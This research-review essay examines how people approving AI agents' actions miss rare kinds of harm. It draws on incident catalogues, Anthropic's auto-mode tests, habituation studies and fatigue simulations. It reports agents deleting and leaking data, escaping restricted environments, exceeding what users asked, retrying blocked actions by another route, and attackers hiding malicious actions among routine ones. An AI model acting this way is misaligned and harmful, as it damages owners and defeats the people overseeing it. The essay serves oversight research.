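Approvers have no agreed list of harms to look for. *Owner-Harm* (2026) names eight kinds of harm to an agent's owner, including exposing private data, destroying files and letting an attacker take control of the agent. Claude Code's classifier comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts into four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Because the first group combines deletions with leaks, a single miss rate for it could hide that reviewers catch one and miss the other.

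These lists also tend to mix harms, such as leaks, with their causes, such as planted instructions. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, recorded the two separately for 199 incidents that came to light between January 2025 and October 2026. In 72 of these, an agent did real harm outside a test. The most common harm was data loss (32 incidents), followed by disclosure of data (10) and agents getting out of a restricted environment (10). Only 2 of the 72 involved planted instructions, compared with 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products. Someone who learned about agents from security research would therefore expect a very different mix of dangers from the one in reports of real harm.

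Neither mix shows what approvers encounter. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*, and they warn that such a collection can't provide failure rates because nobody knows how many actions agents took in total. Catalogues also leave out most of the harmful requests that approvers refused. Reports probably exaggerate how much more common deletions are than copied passwords, because a deleted database is hard to overlook and a copied password may never be discovered.

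Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But flagged sessions are not typical, and Anthropic didn't break the figures down by kind of harm. Some kinds are probably much rarer than others, but there seem to be no public figures on how rare each one is.

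### How approval differs from the search experiments

Approving an agent's action is like the search tasks in the experiments because one answer covers many categories, some much rarer than others. The categories are also broad. For example, an agent can leak a secret by pushing code to a public repository, posting a script on a sharing site or putting a password in a web address. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of data leak. People searching for pictures missed more members of broad categories than exact pictures, especially when the targets were rare, so rare harms should be easier to miss when their categories are broad.

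Harms are also less clearly defined than hats or chairs. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), agreement among people judging whether agents had behaved harmfully was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some apparent misses will therefore be disagreements about what the approver should have refused.

Approval differs from the experiments in other ways. The directions of effect in this table are inferences, since nobody seems to have varied these features with approvers.

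| Difference from the experiments | Likely effect on misses of rare kinds |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests of any kind are rare | More |
| The request is text, often a single line | Fewer from not looking |
| The evidence may lie outside the request | More |
| Approvers seldom learn what they missed | Unclear, perhaps more |
| A miss can do far more harm than a needless refusal | Fewer |
| Attackers disguise some requests | More |

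In most experiments with several categories, half the displays contained a target. But approvers see long runs of harmless requests, so they will probably miss harmful ones because these are rare overall (the ordinary low-prevalence effect), as well as because some kinds are rarer than others. Approvers can get into the habit of pressing "allow", as participants in the laboratory did with "absent".

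A one-line command contains little to search through, so failing to look should cause fewer misses than it does in a crowded display. Approvers could still miss many dangers by failing to recognise them, since LaBerge and Tweedy found that rarity had an effect even when there was nothing to search through. Reading hundreds of lines of changed code is more like visual search, because an approver can skip the line that matters.

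A harmful request can contain no sign of danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the approver can spot the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier copying. Lowering the threshold for refusal wouldn't help unless the approver refused nearly everything.

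Such gaps between cause and effect may be common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run and took a median of two-thirds of the run's length to show. These were failed tasks, not harmful requests, but an approver who sees only the latest step would have the same difficulty.

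Approvers get little feedback, and it is lopsided. They soon notice if they refuse a harmless request, because the work stalls, but they may never find out if they allow a leak. In a task where people judged coloured dots, feedback made them less willing to call a dot blue once blue dots were rare. Approvers may likewise become reluctant to refuse requests, especially when the harm leaves no visible trace. However, people without feedback sometimes became more willing to call a dot blue, so this is far from certain.

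High stakes should reduce misses, because the formula for the best threshold gives a more cautious threshold when a miss would do more harm. But an approver is often also the person waiting for the work. Refusing an action delays them immediately, while a leak may hurt someone else months later, so they will probably be less cautious than the formula implies they should be.

Missing a second kind of harm in an action matters less than missing a second weapon in a bag, because refusing the action for one harm prevents both. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents tend to look for another way to do the job after a refusal. The new attempt may avoid only the harm that the approver noticed, so the approver may have to check again.

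### How well approvers do

In the largest test of approvers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

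People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that pressing "allow" becomes a habit. But unless the dangerous prompts appeared at random positions, part of the drop could have another cause, such as careless people clicking through more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, and its report on the experiment doesn't include the number of harmless requests the testers refused. But the testers' miss rate was 86%, so real users could do much better and still perform badly.

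In Anthropic's data, adding a human check to the automatic classifier would also have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, much as two baggage screeners tend to miss the same threats.

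Programmers also review agents' work after it is done, when an agent submits a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 such reviews by 400 people, each with at least ten reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of people's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. It rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects over the same months, the approval rate for code written by humans fell.

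Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than growing, justified trust, but their evidence doesn't clearly favor habit. If agents' code had improved, reviewers would also have approved more of it and commented less, without becoming more lenient toward human authors. The researchers found that a reviewer's experience mattered more than the calendar date, but the two are hard to separate because they rise together for any one reviewer. The study also didn't measure how much of the approved code was faulty, so it can't give a miss rate.

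Approvers' own accounts fit the habit explanation. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful with repetition. They approved familiar prompts with little scrutiny, and under time pressure they sometimes didn't review a request at all.

If reviewing tires people, asking them to review more could make an agent *less* safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this with a simulation based on 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted toward difficult cases. A guard gives each action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. In one version, the simulated reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 reviews. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays. When the guard sent this reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent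 only the riskiest 64% of actions.

In the simulation, an attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attack hidden among 50 routine actions succeeded 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, an attack hidden among the same number still failed.

These results follow largely from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on, so it is unrealistic to assume that a reviewer starts out perfect. The simulated reviewer is also equally reliable for every kind of harm. If approvers behave like the observers in search experiments, their reliability should drop more for the rare kinds.

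Sending approvers fewer routine requests might also help by raising the share of requests they see that are harmful. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful and a filter removes 800 harmless ones, that share rises from 1% to 5%. The search experiments suggest that people miss fewer targets at 5%, though the rare kinds of harm would still be rare compared with the common ones.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem goes beyond fatigue. People who hand their work to agents get less practice at it, and may lose the skill they need to judge whether the agent did it well. This is a position paper based on earlier research on automation, and it reports no new experiment with approvers. If its argument is right, approvers could lose the ability to recognise some harms as well as the habit of looking for them, and breaks alone wouldn't restore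 that ability.

### Do approvers miss some kinds more than others?

Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each decide whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the bad requests. They approved 33% when they also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fullest display, which connected the relevant steps in a single statement, reduced this to 24%, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with this display than with the ordinary prompt (86% against 92%).

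The researchers also compared requests that were visibly wrong with those that were wrong only because of earlier steps:

| Display | Visible in the request: approved | Depends on earlier steps: approved |
|---|---|---|
| Log of earlier steps | 10 of 40 (25%) | 29 of 80 (36%) |
| Connected statement | 7 of 40 (18%) | 22 of 80 (28%) |

People did worse on the second type even though it was twice as common, presumably because it was harder. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. The two types involve the same kind of harm but differ in where the evidence is found.

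Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, comes closer to a comparison by kind. People without a background in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day, which they got through in a matter of minutes. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. These are the results for the 34 people who had to approve every action:

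| Action nobody had asked for | People who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 (88%) |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 12 (35%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 (35%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 (35%) |
| Read private messages | 12 (35%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 (32%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 (21%) |

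People were about equally likely to approve unrequested spending, deletion, and reading of private data. The largest gap was between the phone call and the public post, which a single rate for "sending messages" would have hidden. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, since some users would welcome a call to the airport.

Neither study made a kind of harm common for some approvers and rare for others, as Godwin and colleagues did with weapons and explosives. So the central finding of the search experiments has not been tested on approvers. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how common violations are.

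Anthropic also tested an automatic reviewer, a classifier, on two kinds of action it should block. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, but only 5.7% of 1,000 made-up attempts to leak data. These miss rates don't prove that leaks are easier to catch, because one set was real and the other artificial, and with only 52 real actions, the true miss rate for that kind could be about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

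### Measures worth trying

The search experiments suggest several ways to protect approvers against missing rare harms. All of them are inferences until someone tests them on approvers.

Employers should measure miss rates separately for each kind of harm, because approvers can have a good overall rate and still miss every leak. This requires an agreed list of kinds and people to label the cases. A leak caused by a planted instruction should count under both kinds, or the results will depend on which label someone chose. Because approvers could catch every harm by refusing every action, employers also need to count needless refusals.

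Real cases are too rare to supply these rates, so employers would have to plant some. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in agents' output and treating missed ones as a sign that the approver needs a break, a different task or more training. The planted cases should include the rare kinds, because in Becker's experiments planting one letter didn't help people find the other. Planting dangerous deletions may therefore do little to help approvers catch leaks. Cases can be planted safely, as in Anthropic's experiment, by changing the text of the prompt but not what the agent would run.

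Planted cases take up approvers' time and may make them refuse more harmless requests. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance. If approvers know their scores matter, they may learn to recognise planted cases instead of real dangers.

A prompt could also ask a separate question about each of the most serious kinds of action, such as "Does this send anything outside the company?" and "Does this delete anything that can't be restored?" In Nartker's experiments, misses fell only when people had to give a separate answer for every target. At five seconds per question, asking three questions about each of 100 daily requests would take 25 minutes a day. Approvers could also start answering without checking, since the right answer would nearly always be "no".

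Separate questions may also lead to needless refusals. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested AI agents that had to answer permission pop-ups on phones. When told to work through the decision in four steps, the agents granted almost no permissions they didn't need, but they also began refusing many that they did need. People may react differently to such instructions.

The timing of the questions probably matters. In another part of Yan's study, 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: allow it, never allow it, or ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 67% of them, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules and decided on every action individually. Thinking about each kind in advance didn't make people stricter later. It might have made them less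 strict, but the study can't establish that, because some of the 35 joined after random assignment had ended and the rules determined which requests people saw.

Finally, an employer could assign a reviewer to check only for one rare, serious kind of harm. A reviewer who checked only for leaks would hardly ever see one, so they would need a steady supply of planted leaks. An automatic check doesn't have this problem. Anthropic's classifier blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted. Anthropic already checks for leaks automatically, with a rule that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination.

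Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic check that tracked where each file's contents had come from. With the check, one agent did something forbidden in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The check caught 95% of violations visible in the request and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps.

If an automatic check stops nearly all leaks, the approver will see even fewer of them and get even less practice. So an employer shouldn't count on the approver to catch the leaks that the check misses, especially since people in Anthropic's experiment caught only 5% of the commands that got past the classifier.

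### How large a test would have to be

To estimate a miss rate to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

cases, where p is the true miss rate. The number is largest when p is one half. With a margin of ten percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 cases. An employer who wants a separate rate for each of eight kinds of harm needs 768 cases. If one request in 100 is a planted case, approvers will have to work through 76,800 requests.

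A team of 20 people who each handle 100 requests a day would need about 38 working days to complete the test. Each person would see only about five planted cases of each kind, so the test could estimate the team's miss rate but not any one person's. The margin of error would be wider than ten percentage points if miss rates varied a lot between approvers, because the formula is valid only if every case is independent.

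A smaller test can be misleading even if approvers catch every planted leak. If their true miss rate were 9.5%, they would still catch all of 30 planted leaks 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect result can't rule out a miss rate of almost 10%. Using a slightly different method, Wang, Alam and colleagues put the upper limit at 11% for 30 runs without an event. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss.

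Planted cases also change the frequencies that the employer wants to study. Suppose that harmful deletions really occur once in 1,000 requests and leaks once in 10,000. Planting one case in 100 requests, spread equally over eight kinds, adds 1.25 cases of each kind per 1,000 requests:

| Kind | Real cases per 1,000 requests | With planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 1.0 | 2.25 |
| Leaks | 0.1 | 1.35 |

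Planting the test cases makes leaks more than thirteen times as common. Deletions, normally ten times as common as leaks, become less than twice as common. If rarity makes approvers miss leaks, the test will probably make them look better at catching leaks than they normally are. Planting cases more slowly would reduce this problem but make the test longer. Automatic checks are easier to test. If their answers don't depend on how many harmful cases they have just processed, a tester can run all 768 cases through them without any ordinary requests in between.

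Another solution is to show each person only one planted case, as Anthropic did. If its 1,053 dangerous commands had been split evenly among eight kinds, each kind would have had about 132, enough to estimate miss rates near the overall 86% to within about six percentage points. Publishing the miss rate for each kind would show which kinds people find hardest to catch.

To show whether approvers miss some kinds of harmful action because they are rare, an experimenter would have to make deletions common and leaks rare for half the approvers, do the reverse for the other half, and use the same planted cases for both. Distinguishing a 50% miss rate from a 30% one would take about 90 rare cases in each half. That would require 1,800 requests per half if the rare kind appeared in 5% of requests, and 90,000 if it appeared in one in 1,000. A first experiment would therefore have to use frequencies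 well above those that approvers probably face.
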